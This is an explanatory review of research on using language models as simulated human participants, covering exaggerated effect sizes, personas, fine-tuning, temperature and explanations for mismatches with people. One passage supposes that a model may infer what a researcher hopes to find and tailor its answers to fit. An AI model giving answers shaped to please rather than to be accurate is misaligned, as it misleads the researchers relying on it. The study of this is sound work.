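With so little randomness, nearly all the variety has to come from the personal information. When Park and colleagues left that information out and ran the model 200 times, all 200 answers were identical on 83% of the questions. Adding demographics moved the model only a little from these default answers. Simulated participants with demographics matched the default 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time. With surveys and interviews, they matched the default 64% of the time and the person 73%.

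More information doesn't always have this benefit. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on digital twins, simulated participants built from detailed data about particular people. They gave the model more than 500 survey answers per person. According to Park and colleagues, these twins stayed close to the model's default answers, varied too little from person to person, and barely improved on simulated participants built from demographics alone. The two studies differ in their models, their questions and the information they supplied, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

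### The older model gave more varied answers

Park and colleagues first ran their simulations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When they gave the model demographics, its answers to the social survey had 0.94 of the human spread, so there was very little narrowing to correct. Giving it surveys and interviews didn't widen the spread (0.91).

GPT-4o also exaggerated the experimental effects less. With interviews, its median ratio was 3.3, compared with 5.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. Narrow spread accounted for a similar share of the exaggeration in both models, 33% for GPT-4o and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. By the same calculation as in the table of multipliers, GPT-4o's raw effects were about 2.3 times too large, and its narrow spread added a factor of 1.5. Both factors were slightly larger for Claude Opus 5.5, the newer model.

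GPT-4o's answers had a more human spread than Claude Opus 5.5's, but it simulated individuals less well, with accuracy about four percentage points lower on the social survey. Its answers varied more partly because they were less stable. When Park and colleagues reran the interview-based simulation for 100 people, GPT-4o repeated 79% of its answers, while the people repeated 81% of theirs. Random answers can bring the standard deviation, and therefore *d*, closer to the human value without capturing real differences between people.

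The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because the prompts differed. GPT-4o received extra notes about each person, which it had written in the role of various social scientists, and it reasoned through every answer option before choosing. Still, the result suggests that newer and more accurate models won't necessarily give less uniform answers.

### What five experiments can show about order

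Across the five experiments, the correlation between simulated and human effects was between 0.91 and 0.94, whether the simulation used personas, surveys, interviews, or surveys and interviews together. This is much higher than the 0.31 in the twelve classic experiments. With surveys and interviews together, the correlation is 0.92 and the slope is about 6, which suggests that the simulation ranks effects well and mainly gets their scale wrong.

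With demographics, the correlation was only 0.05, but the power experiment is to blame. Its human effect is the second smallest of the five, and its simulated *d* of 32.4 swamps the others. Park and colleagues therefore recalculated the correlation with Cohen's *h* for the two experiments with yes/no outcomes:

*h* = 2 × arcsin(√*p*₁) − 2 × arcsin(√*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of participants who choose the option in each condition. Unlike *d*, *h* can't go above π (about 3.14), however uniform the answers are. Although the simulated participants' answers are the same in both calculations, using *h* changes the power effect to 3.06 for them and 0.33 for people, and raises the correlation from 0.05 to 0.87.

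The high correlations are also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.99 for surveys and interviews, and they depend mostly on two experiments. People showed a large effect in the conflict experiment and almost none in the harm experiment, and the simulation reproduced that contrast. The other three human effects lie between 0.33 and 0.41, too close together to rank with confidence. The simulated effects for those three experiments range from 0.81 to 2.71, and the smallest is in the experiment where the human effect was largest. These three experiments are the more relevant test for the health agency with ten similar messages, and they provide no evidence that the simulation could pick the best message.

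In the harm experiment, the human effect was not significant (*d* = 0.04, *p* = 0.52). The model produced significant positive effects when given demographics (0.23) or personas (0.16), and a significant negative effect when given surveys (−0.16). When given interviews, with or without surveys, it produced no significant effect, which matches the human result.

This is encouraging for interviews, but it is only one experiment. The human estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.16, so the persona result could be close to the true effect. A separate replication project found the effect in other participants. The human null result may therefore be specific to this sample or due to chance, and a simulation that shows a small positive effect isn't clearly wrong.

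The choice of experiments limits the conclusions too. Park and colleagues took them from a set of 41 published studies and kept only those with effects large enough to detect with about 1,000 people. Simulations of much weaker effects could behave differently. The original papers appeared between 2015 and 2017, so Claude Opus 5.5 may have learned their results in training, which could help it get the direction of the effects right. Park and colleagues added the measures of distortion and the survey-based simulations after preregistering the study. Three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, but only after the team had collected the data.

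### Training on people's answers

Another approach is to train a model on human answers to the same questions. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights, by continuing its training on some participants' surveys and interviews along with their answers, including those from the five experiments. They then had it predict the other participants' answers.

The median ratio of simulated to human *d* fell to 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 1.4. In the individual experiments, the ratios were:

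| | Ratio to human *d* |
|---|---|
| Blame | 2.0 |
| Fairness | 0.0 |
| Conflict | 1.0 |
| Harm for money | 0.9 |
| Power | 1.2 |

The model was close in three experiments, doubled the effect in one and missed it entirely in another, so a median of 1.0 doesn't mean that all the effects were right. The result for a second version, which Park and colleagues fine-tuned with demographics alone, is even more misleading. This version erased three of the four clear effects, and its median ratio was 0.0. By their measure, it still removed 86% of the distortion, because 0.0 is much closer to 1 than 8.2 is.

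This kind of fine-tuning also requires human data from the experiment the researcher wants to simulate, and anyone with those data can already estimate the human effect. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the model no longer generalises to new studies, so its success mostly shows that a model can learn the size of an effect from examples.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

Uniform answers distort comparisons between groups of people much as they distort comparisons between conditions. Suppose that 65% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. If every simulated participant gives the most common answer in their party, support becomes 100% among Democrats and 0% among Republicans, and the gap grows from 25 points to 100. If the true figures were 65% and 55%, both would become 100% and the gap would disappear. Whether the gap grows or disappears depends on whether the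 groups are on opposite sides of 50%.

When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared simulated respondents with its own surveys, the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith and colleagues, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, September 2026). These two errors probably go together, since a group whose members all agree will usually stand out more from other groups.

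Pew's simulated respondents were digital twins, so the problem also affects simulated participants based on more than a few demographic details. In the project's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and colleagues say that the twins were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A simulated gap between two parties can therefore be wrong because the model exaggerates both sides or because it gets one of them wrong.

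Park and colleagues found a similar pattern for ideology. Across the political and social questions in their survey, the average absolute correlation between people's answers and their ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 for participants simulated from demographics and 0.38 for those simulated from surveys and interviews. The model made both conservatives and liberals too consistent in their views, and using surveys and interviews instead of demographics removed about 60% of the excess correlation.

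Researchers often also want to know whether a treatment works better for some groups than for others. Park and colleagues compared the effects in their five experiments between pairs of groups, such as women and men or liberals and conservatives, which gave 30 comparisons. In the human data, only two of the 30 differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The simulated participants showed many more:

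| | Significant differences | Of these, not significant in people | Median size relative to human difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 12 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Persona | 10 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Surveys | 9 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Interview | 10 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Surveys and interview | 12 | 11 | 2.1 |

The correlation between simulated and human differences was at most 0.28, and it was slightly negative when the simulations used demographics. Some of the extra simulated differences could still be real, since the human sample may have been too small to detect them. Richer information made the simulated differences smaller but not much less common. A researcher using these simulations to decide which group to target with a message would have found many significant differences but had little reason to trust them.

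## Why a model's response to a treatment differs from people's

Uniform answers inflate Cohen's *d*, but they can't explain why raw effects are too large in some experiments and almost absent in others. In those cases the treatment must shift a model's average answer more or less than it shifts people's. There are five main explanations: the model gives only the most typical answer, it fills in unstated details differently in each condition, it recognises the experiment, it reasons its way to a correct answer, or the text leaves out whatever changed people's answers. Several could be true at once.

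### Giving the most typical answer

People who read the same question give a range of answers, but a model may nearly always give the most probable answer for the kind of person it is simulating. A treatment then changes the simulated result only if it changes which answer is most probable.

Suppose that people's support for a policy is normally distributed and that they say yes when their support is above a fixed threshold. A short argument raises everyone's support by 0.3 standard deviations. If 45% say yes without the argument, the threshold lies 0.13 standard deviations above the average. The argument moves the average to 0.17 above the threshold, so 57% say yes. If only 20% say yes to begin with, the same argument raises agreement to 29%. A model that always gives the majority answer would turn these two modest effects into a huge one and nothing at all:

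| | Yes without the argument | Yes with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, closely divided | 45% | 57% | 12 points |
| Majority-answer model | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| People, mostly opposed | 20% | 29% | 9 points |
| Majority-answer model | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

This can happen even when the model's answers aren't unanimous. Suppose the model raises the odds of a yes to the fourth power, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. The first effect then grows from 12 points to 44 (the model's yes rate rises from 31% to 75%), and the second shrinks from 9 points to about 2.5 (0.4% to 2.9%). At the fourth power, small effects grow when between a third and two-thirds of people say yes, and shrink outside that range.

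The majority-answer model also distorts the ranking of treatments. Three messages that raise support by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations would move people from 45% agreement to 49%, 53% and 57%. The model would show effects of 0, 100 and 100 points, so the health agency couldn't tell the best message from the second best.

The way developers train chatbots gives some reason to expect them to choose the most popular answer more often than people do. A model first learns to predict text, and it does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Developers then train it further to give answers that people rate highly, which favours the most popular answer. If 57% of raters prefer a yes and 43% a no, a model that always says yes pleases the rater 57% of the time, while a model that says yes 57% of the time pleases the rater only 51% of the time.

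*SimBench* has the most direct evidence. It compares 13 models before and after instruction tuning, further training that makes a model follow requests. It uses normalised entropy to measure how divided people were on each question, from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when answers are spread evenly over the options. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed, and lowered them where people were most divided. The gain disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, roughly a 24 to 76 split on a yes/no question. When questions were grouped by entropy, the correlation across groups between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942.

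In a mediation analysis from the same study, tuning lost about 1.7 points by making the predicted answers less spread out, but gained about 6.5 points in other ways, probably because the tuned models followed the instructions better.

*SimBench* supports the premise that tuned models concentrate on common answers, but it doesn't show that this distorts treatment effects, because its questions had no treatment and control conditions. Part of the difference between tuned and untuned models could also come from the method, since *SimBench* read the probabilities directly from the untuned models but asked the tuned ones to write out percentages.

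Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, compared 25 simulated treatment effects with the human ones. The average error in Cohen's *d* was 0.80 for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, but between 1.25 and 3.90 for three stronger models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). Ye and colleagues attribute the larger errors to instruction tuning and similar training. But the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

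The Qwen model's own answers could also be close to all-or-none. Ye and colleagues gave it notes about an invented person and replaced three untidy habits with tidy ones, one at a time. The model predicted how much this person would enjoy maintaining employee records, from 1 to 5. Its average prediction was 1.12 with no tidy habits, 1.11 with one, 1.25 with two and 4.96 with all three. A version that the researchers had trained on human data rose much more evenly, from 2.26 to 2.87, 3.57 and 4.35. The example covers only one invented person, and there are no human ratings to show which predictions are right, but a jump like this would make some treatments appear to have very large effects and others almost none.

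### Why the framing experiment doesn't fit

The majority-answer explanation fits the results for Knobe's chairman well. Most people call the harm intentional and most don't call the help intentional, so a model that follows the majority should call the harm intentional nearly 100% of the time and the help nearly 0%, as the simulated participants did. It would also explain why scores for agreement on existence cluster near 0 and 1.

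The framing experiment is harder to explain. In its best-known problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. The first saves 200 people for certain. The second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group reads about the same programmes in terms of deaths. In that version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, while under the second there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 72% chose the first programme when the text described lives saved, but 22% did when it described deaths.

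The human majority changes sides when the wording changes, so a model that always gave the majority answer would exaggerate the effect of wording. But most of the agent designs that Liu and colleagues tested favored the sure option under both wordings, so they were not following the human majority. The wording may still have had some effect on them. If 99% chose the sure option under one wording and 60% under the other, the difference would be 39 points, compared with 50 for people.

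The explanation can still hold if the "typical" answer is the model's most probable one, whether or not most people give it. A model that very strongly favours sure options could shift somewhat under the second wording and still give the sure option a probability above 50%. This version is harder to test, because human data alone no longer predict which effects will be too large. A researcher would need to read the model's probabilities for both options in both conditions, before it outputs an answer, and check whether the treatment shifts them by about as much as it shifts people's choices.

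### Filling in what the text leaves out

Changing the price in a survey doesn't change a person's memory of what the product cost last week. A simulated shopper's past comes only from the prompt, which includes the price, so changing the price can change that past too. If a higher price makes the model respond as though the shop were more expensive, the researcher has unintentionally changed the type of shop along with the price.

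In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal price in eleven equal steps and asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details missing from the text. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher values for the price the shopper had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. None of these should depend on a price that a researcher has picked at random.

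The researchers then asked 991 Americans and the model whether they would buy each product at a given price. People bought less as prices rose, but the model's purchases first rose with price and then fell, even when the researchers excluded prices of zero. The assumed details could explain this curve. A very cheap product may seem close to its expiry date, and an expensive one may seem reasonable if its competitors cost more too.

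The arithmetic is simple:

simulated effect = effect of the treatment + effect of what the model changes along with it

Suppose each extra dollar on a product's price lowers purchases by 10 percentage points, and each extra dollar on a competitor's price raises them by 8. If the simulation has the competitor's price rising by 90 cents for every dollar added to the product's price, the simulated effect is −10 + 0.9 × 8, or −2.8 points per dollar instead of −10. If the other changes in the simulation affect purchases in the same direction as the treatment, the simulated effect is too large.

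Gui and Toubia argue that a better model won't solve this problem, because the prompt is ambiguous. It can be read as a question about what customers do when a researcher sets the price at $8, or about what they do in shops where the price happens to be $8. The two questions have different correct answers, so a model can't get both right if they come with the same prompt. Most text that mentions prices describes ordinary shops, so a model could easily answer the second question when the researcher meant the first.

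Stating the missing details in the prompt can cause a new error. When the prompt for a simulation of Coca-Cola purchases gave a fixed price for the competitor, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and otherwise refused. Real shoppers often don't check the other price, and some simply prefer Coca-Cola. Mentioning the competitor's price apparently led the model to give it far too much weight. In another test, adding personal characteristics to the prompt reduced the errors at first, but adding more eventually increased them again.

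Gui and Toubia prefer "unblinding", which means telling the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. For GPT-4o mini, this reduced the average error in the share of people buying at each price from 53 percentage points to 40. Across the GPT models they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, the error fell by between 1% and just over 60%.

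Unblinding also reduced the average error of a version of GPT-4o mini trained on human answers about other kinds of products. The error was 13.4 points when both training and testing used the original prompt and 11.3 when both used the unblinded one. Mixing irrelevant records of Amazon purchases into the training data raised the error to 23.3 points with the original prompt but only to 12.0 with the unblinded one.

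Still, besides changing the information about randomisation, the unblinded prompt changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may come from asking for a prediction instead of role-play. The error measure is also an imperfect guide to treatment effects, because a simulation could come closer to the average share of buyers and still get the slope of the demand curve wrong.

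People also infer things that a text doesn't state. A participant who sees an unusually high price may suspect better quality, and that suspicion becomes part of the human effect. Hidden assumptions can therefore explain the difference only if the model infers different things than people do, or relies more on what it infers. Gui and Toubia's pricing results make this plausible for prices. Many other simulations, including the survey experiments of Hewitt and colleagues, use prompts that are blind in the same sense, but it is unknown whether hidden assumptions caused the exaggeration there.

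### Recognising the experiment

Textbooks, articles and websites often describe the twelve classic experiments, usually with their results. A model could have learned from these that people blame the chairman for harm, and answer accordingly. It could also infer what the researcher hopes to find and give answers that fit, as human participants sometimes do. In both cases, effects from famous studies should depend on whether the model recognises the study or its purpose.

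Liu and colleagues tested this by rewriting two of the studies. One version paraphrased the text, and another replaced the names of people, places and institutions with general descriptions. They ran four models three times on each version. The scores for agreement on existence hardly changed:

| | Original | Paraphrased | Without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | 0.968 | 0.924 | 0.916 |
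| Trust game | 0.352 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

They also showed two models the materials and asked each whether it recognised the study. DeepSeek V3.2 identified Knobe's experiment every time and GPT OSS 120b only 5% of the time, but both scored above 0.99. For the trust game, the two models identified the source 95% and 65% of the time, but scored only 0.293 and 0.353. Being able to name a study is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to reproduce its effect.

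This is good evidence, at least for these two experiments, that models don't succeed only by remembering. It is much weaker evidence about the size of effects, because the score for Knobe's experiment is close to 1 whether the simulated effect is 59 points, as in people, or 96. If recognizing the experiment raised the effect from 59 points to a near-unanimous 96, removing the names could bring it back to 59 without lowering the score much.

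The rewritten versions also keep the structure, quantities and answer options of the originals. A story about a nameless executive who doesn't care about harming the environment is still recognisable as Knobe's. A model may draw on what it has learned about an experiment even when it can't name the author.

Liu and colleagues add that the overall scores are low even though memory should have raised them. Memory should raise the scores if a model remembers how many people gave each answer. But if it remembers only the main finding and gives that answer as every participant, it would exaggerate the effect and score worse on effect size.

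In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), Gao, Burtch and colleagues found a sign that a model's familiarity with a game affects how it plays. They asked several models to write out the instructions for two economic games. The models did so correctly 75–100% of the time for the beauty contest, but almost never for the 11–20 money request game, which is newer and less famous. Earlier researchers had found that models reasoned at least as many steps ahead as people in the beauty contest. In the money request game, most models reasoned fewer steps ahead than people. But the games also have different rules, so familiarity may not be the only reason for the difference.

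To separate these possibilities further, researchers can name the experiment in half of the prompts and, independently, replace the familiar content in some with invented content that has the same structure. An effect that appears only when the prompt names the experiment suggests that the model is reproducing a known result. An effect that appears with the familiar content but disappears with the invented content suggests that the model remembers the familiar content. If the effect remains when the experiment is unnamed and the content is invented, neither the name nor remembered wording can fully explain it, although the model could still have learned the general pattern.

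Unblinding, which tells the model about the experiment, is consistent with this explanation. Gui and Toubia tell the model how the prices were chosen but not what the study is expected to find, and they ask for a prediction about people who know neither.

### Reasoning towards the right answer

Developers train models to solve problems correctly, and much of their training text gives advice on how people should decide. If simulated participants reason better than people, they should show weaker effects wherever the human effect comes from a mistake or an impulse.

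When a stock suddenly attracts a lot of attention, people tend to buy more of it, but the simulated investors in *Too Smart to be Human* (Garcia, 2026) bought 45% less. They also lacked the common human habit of selling winning investments too early and keeping losing ones too long. Garcia suggests this is because models learn more from advice about investing than from descriptions of what investors do. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, though. The simulated investors who were meant to follow the crowd often cited a surge in trading costs as their reason for not buying, so attention may not have been the only thing that changed.

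The framing experiment fits this explanation better than it fits the majority-answer one. The two wordings describe the same outcomes, so a consistent decision-maker would choose the same programme both times. Knobe's experiment fits less easily. The chairman has the same attitude to harming the environment as to helping it, so a more consistent reasoner should arguably judge the two cases more alike than people do, but the models judged them less alike.

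The 11–20 game tests how many steps ahead a player reasons. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The simplest choice is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. According to Gao and colleagues, the typical human choice is 17, which is three steps from 20.

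Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each played the game 1,000 times in early 2024. The more advanced models, except GPT-3.5, mostly chose 20 or 19. Those choices show less strategic reasoning than people's do, whereas the explanation predicts more.

Their choices weren't close to the game-theoretic solution either. In equilibrium, every amount that players use must earn the same on average. Asking for 20 earns 20 for certain. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the share of players who ask for 20, so that share must be 5%. The same reasoning gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, with the remaining 25% at 15. Equilibrium players would therefore choose 19 or 20 only 15% of the time.

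Variants of the game work as treatments, and the models again responded too little in some cases and too much in others. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People then chose 19 more often and reasoned fewer steps ahead on average. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their choices, while GPT-3.5 moved towards 12, which would imply reasoning eight steps ahead. In another variant, any request below 20 costs the player the same amount. People's choices barely changed, but those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed a lot.

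Gao and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, and the explanations had little in common. Claude 3 Opus's stated reason for requesting more was fairness to the other player. Some Claude models' explanations assigned the bonus to the player who requested one shekel more. GPT-4's stated reason for choosing 19 was to avoid losses, but it also chose 19 when losses were fixed. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but these explanations show no sign of a single bias towards rationality.

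These models are more than two years old. Current ones are much better at following rules and solving problems, so they probably misread instructions less often, though they could be more prone to excessive strategic reasoning. The 2024 results show that excessive rationality didn't explain the older models' errors in this game, but it could still explain errors by newer models.

Another way to test this explanation is to let the same model reason for longer, which should worsen the match with people if careful reasoning makes answers less human. In *SimBench*, a reasoning budget lowered the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 40.8 to 39.5, and step-by-step prompts lowered that of GPT-4.1 from 34.6 to 33.1. But more reasoning effort raised o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0, and step-by-step prompts left DeepSeek-V3's almost unchanged. *SimBench* suggests that deliberate reasoning may be too rational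 to match people's quick judgements, but changes this small and inconsistent don't support a strong version of that idea. The models were also predicting how a group would answer, which may require different reasoning from playing one person.

### Missing money, time pressure and experience

A model that only reads a description of a treatment may respond differently from people if the human effect depends on real stakes, limited time or personal memories. A player in a real trust game can lose money. A person who has to answer quickly has less time to think, while telling a model that it has ten seconds doesn't shorten its computation. Someone who recalls a quarrel with a friend is remembering something that happened to them.

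The missing element changes the effect only if it changes one condition more than the other. In the bargaining experiment, for example, hypothetical payments made students more generous when their partner couldn't refuse. If offers that the partner could refuse stayed the same, hypothetical money would shrink the difference between the two conditions. A text-only simulation could then produce too small an effect even if it perfectly matched people's answers to hypothetical questions. If hypothetical money raised all offers equally, the difference wouldn't change.

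Liu and colleagues found poor results for strategic games, and Park and colleagues found a narrow spread of simulated answers in economic games. Both findings would be expected if stakes matter, but games differ from other tasks in too many ways for either finding to count as a test of this.

Large errors can also occur when the human participants have nothing at stake. In Gui and Toubia's study, people and the model both answered a hypothetical question about buying groceries, and their demand curves had different shapes. In the five experiments by Park and colleagues, people also responded to written scenarios and questions, and most simulated effects were several times too large.

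*SimBench* reports that models matched people better on opinions and self-descriptions than on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. Models face no real consequences for their choices, but that can't explain the mismatch on the moral dilemmas, because those are hypothetical for people too.

Researchers could test the role of stakes directly by running the unpaid text version on people as well as on the model. If the simulated effect matched the human effect from the text version but not the one from the original study, the missing stakes would explain the gap.

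### Which explanations have direct tests

Gui and Toubia's explanation has the most direct support, because they changed the price and saw the model's unstated assumptions change with it. They also showed that a different prompt reduces the error, although that prompt also changed the model's role. Their evidence comes only from price treatments.

Researchers have tested the premise of the majority-answer mechanism more directly than its consequence. Instruction tuning does help on questions where people agree and hurt where they are divided. The finding that simulated effects are too large in some experiments and too small in others is so far only consistent with the mechanism, and the framing results contradict its simplest version.

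Liu and colleagues tested recognition directly, but in only two studies and with a score that gives little information about the size of an effect. Direct tests of excessive rationality also exist, but they give it little support. Models in the 11–20 game reasoned less deeply than people, and extra reasoning had no consistent effect in *SimBench*. The behavior of Garcia's investors is consistent with excessive rationality but doesn't establish it as the cause. Of the five explanations, the one based on missing money, time pressure and experience has the weakest evidence. The poor results in the games are consistent with it, but no comparison described here varies the stakes for people while giving a model the same text.

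## Personas, backstories, temperature and answer format

Few researchers can retrain a model to respond more like people, but any researcher can change the agent design. The simplest change is to describe the simulated participant differently.

### Four descriptions of the participant

Liu and colleagues ran the twelve classic experiments with four prompts: only instructions for answering, role-play, demographics and a backstory. The role-play prompt adds only the sentence "You are participating in a psychology experiment as a human participant."

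The backstory prompt replaces the list of demographic details with a life story written by one of Google's Gemini models. One invented participant, Christopher Hernandez, is a "landscape architect who finds peace in creating beautiful outdoor spaces" and plays golf with his brother on Sundays. Gemini was told to leave out experiments and problem scenarios, so the stories shouldn't reveal answers.

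Averaging the scores in the companion paper over the ten models gives:

| | Agreement on existence | Concordance | Concordance without Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | 0.460 | 0.102 | 0.104 |
| Role-play | 0.443 | 0.130 | 0.139 |
| Demographics | 0.477 | 0.151 | 0.168 |
| Backstory | 0.470 | 0.148 | 0.144 |

Adding demographics to the role-play prompt raised agreement on existence by 0.034, but half of that gain only offset the drop caused by the role-play sentence. Eight of the ten models improved (*p* = 0.010). When Liu and colleagues resampled the twelve studies, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.008 to 0.076. These results suggest that another model would probably also improve on these twelve studies, but they leave open whether the gain would carry over to other studies, which matters more to someone simulating a new experiment.

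Backstories changed average agreement by only −0.007 because gains and losses cancelled out. Agreement rose by more than 0.02 for 15 of the 45 hypotheses and fell by more than 0.02 for 11. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on the cognitive experiments but fell from 0.45 to 0.20 on the strategic games.

For effect size, demographics look a little more useful. Concordance was higher with demographics than with no identity for nine of the ten models. The benefit of role-play alone is doubtful because it came entirely from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Next 80b. The other eight models barely changed on average. Even with demographics, average concordance was 0.15, far below the ceiling of 0.97.

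The near-tie between demographics and backstories depends on one model, Grok. Its concordance rose from −0.008 with demographics to 0.182 with backstories, by far the largest change between those two prompts. Backstories lowered concordance in eight of the other nine models. Liu and colleagues used Grok 4.3 for the trust game with backstories because Grok 4.1 Fast was no longer available, but this substitution may not explain Grok's whole increase, since the trust game is only one of twelve studies.

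*HumanStudy-Bench* describes the task instructions as identical across the four designs, but the printed backstory prompt adds an instruction that responses "should reflect your background, experiences, and characteristics". Comparing this prompt with the others therefore can't separate the effect of having a story from the effect of the instruction to use it.

Rewording a prompt can change the results even when the information stays the same. Liu and colleagues wrote three such wordings of the demographic prompt. In the drinking study, DeepSeek V3.2's agreement varied by 13.3 percentage points across the three wordings, compared with 24.4 points across the four designs. A researcher who tries two personas in a single study could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the persona.

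### Invented and real information

Gemini wrote Christopher's story from his name, age, gender, education and occupation, and made up everything else, including the golf and the morning walks. These invented details can't improve a prediction of how real people with the given characteristics answer, because they weren't based on any real person's answers. The story may still make simulated answers more varied, but there is no reason for that variety to match the differences between real people.

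Facts from a real person can improve the prediction, because the same person also answers the study's questions. This is probably why surveys and interviews brought Park and colleagues' simulated effects closer to the human ones. A longer invented backstory wouldn't have the same advantage.

Invented details can also be too closely tailored to the question. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of persona on 30 results from security and privacy research. One kind gave only demographics, and the others added an invented life story, a general attitude to security and privacy, or details tailored to the particular test.

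One question was whether people shred or burn personal documents when they dispose of them. With general attitudes in the persona, 461 of 759 simulated participants chose the highest of five answers. With tailored personas, 754 did. The standard deviation fell from 0.73 to 0.10, so the same raw effect would have a Cohen's *d* about seven times as large.

The tailored personas did best on the tests of behaviour, where the average score was 58.6 out of 100, compared with 56.7 for demographics alone. But that score is a poor guide to effect size. It depends on how many times more common a behaviour is in one condition than in the other. When this ratio is between 1 and 100 in the human direction,

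score = 50 + 50 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln(100)

The formula doesn't include the size of the human effect. If people disclose something 1.4 times as often in one condition as in another, a simulation that matches them exactly scores 54, while one with a ratio of 63 scores 95. Li and colleagues present scores above 95 on some behaviour tests as high alignment with people. Unless the human ratios were just as extreme, these scores would mean that the simulations greatly exaggerated the effects.

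The formula can also recover some effects from the scores. In one test, people were more willing to disclose personal information on a casual-looking website than on a professional-looking one. With demographics, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76, which means that its simulated participants disclosed about 11 times as often on the casual site. With tailored personas, it scored 1, which means that they disclosed nearly 50 times as often on the professional site, an even larger effect but in the opposite direction to the human one.

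Li and colleagues also tried a prompt that encouraged the model to weigh convenience, effort, trust and risk, as people do in everyday decisions. It raised the behaviour scores by about 3 points on average and lowered the attitude scores by about 2. Larger effects get higher behaviour scores, so the gain doesn't show that the simulated effects were closer in size to the human ones.

### Which information helps?

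A persona made from real data can still be about the wrong things. Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, simulated 40 product tests from online shopping. In an A/B test, a company shows different visitors one of two versions of a page or advertisement and compares how they respond. Half of the tests measured clicks and half measured subscriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played about 1,000 shoppers, and the researchers checked how often it picked the version that had done better:

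| Information in the personas | Click tests correct | Subscription tests correct |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Demographics only | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Film reviews | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Survey answers | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Public shopping records | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| The shopping platform's own records | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Shopping records did better than film reviews or survey answers, as would be expected if relevance matters. But there were only 20 tests of each kind, so most of the gaps could be due to chance. The main configuration's accuracy also varies between tables in the same paper, from 70% to 80% on clicks and from 80% to 90% on subscriptions.

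The amount of relevant information also seemed to matter. Personas of heavy shoppers with long purchase histories got 15 of the 20 click tests right, compared with 12 for a more representative group with shorter histories. The two groups did equally well on subscriptions. According to Benomar and colleagues, simulations got worse when a persona was based on fewer than about 20 recorded transactions.

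These results measure only the direction of effects. Benomar and colleagues did not score effect size because they reasoned that a company deciding whether to launch a new version mainly needs to know which version is better. A simulation could get all 40 directions right and still make every effect ten times too large.

### Temperature

Another way to make answers more varied is to raise the temperature. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next and then picks one at random. The temperature *T* changes those probabilities before the pick:

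new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest word, and higher ones even out the chances. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model says yes 90% of the time in one condition and 60% of the time in the other:

| Temperature | First condition | Second condition | Raw effect | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
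| Close to 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | Undefined |
| 0.5 | 99% | 69% | 30 points | 0.88 |
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0.74 |
| 2 | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 0.43 |

Temperature therefore changes both the raw effect and the spread of responses. A temperature that brings *d* to the human value in one experiment could give the wrong *d* in the next.

Random variation in a model's answers also doesn't reproduce stable differences between people. Suppose half of a group supports a new tax, half opposes it, and nobody changes their mind within a week. A model that picks yes or no at random matches the group's spread on any one day, but its answers on Monday don't predict its answers on Friday. This matters when a study compares two answers from the same person, or when a researcher wants to know which people respond most to a treatment.

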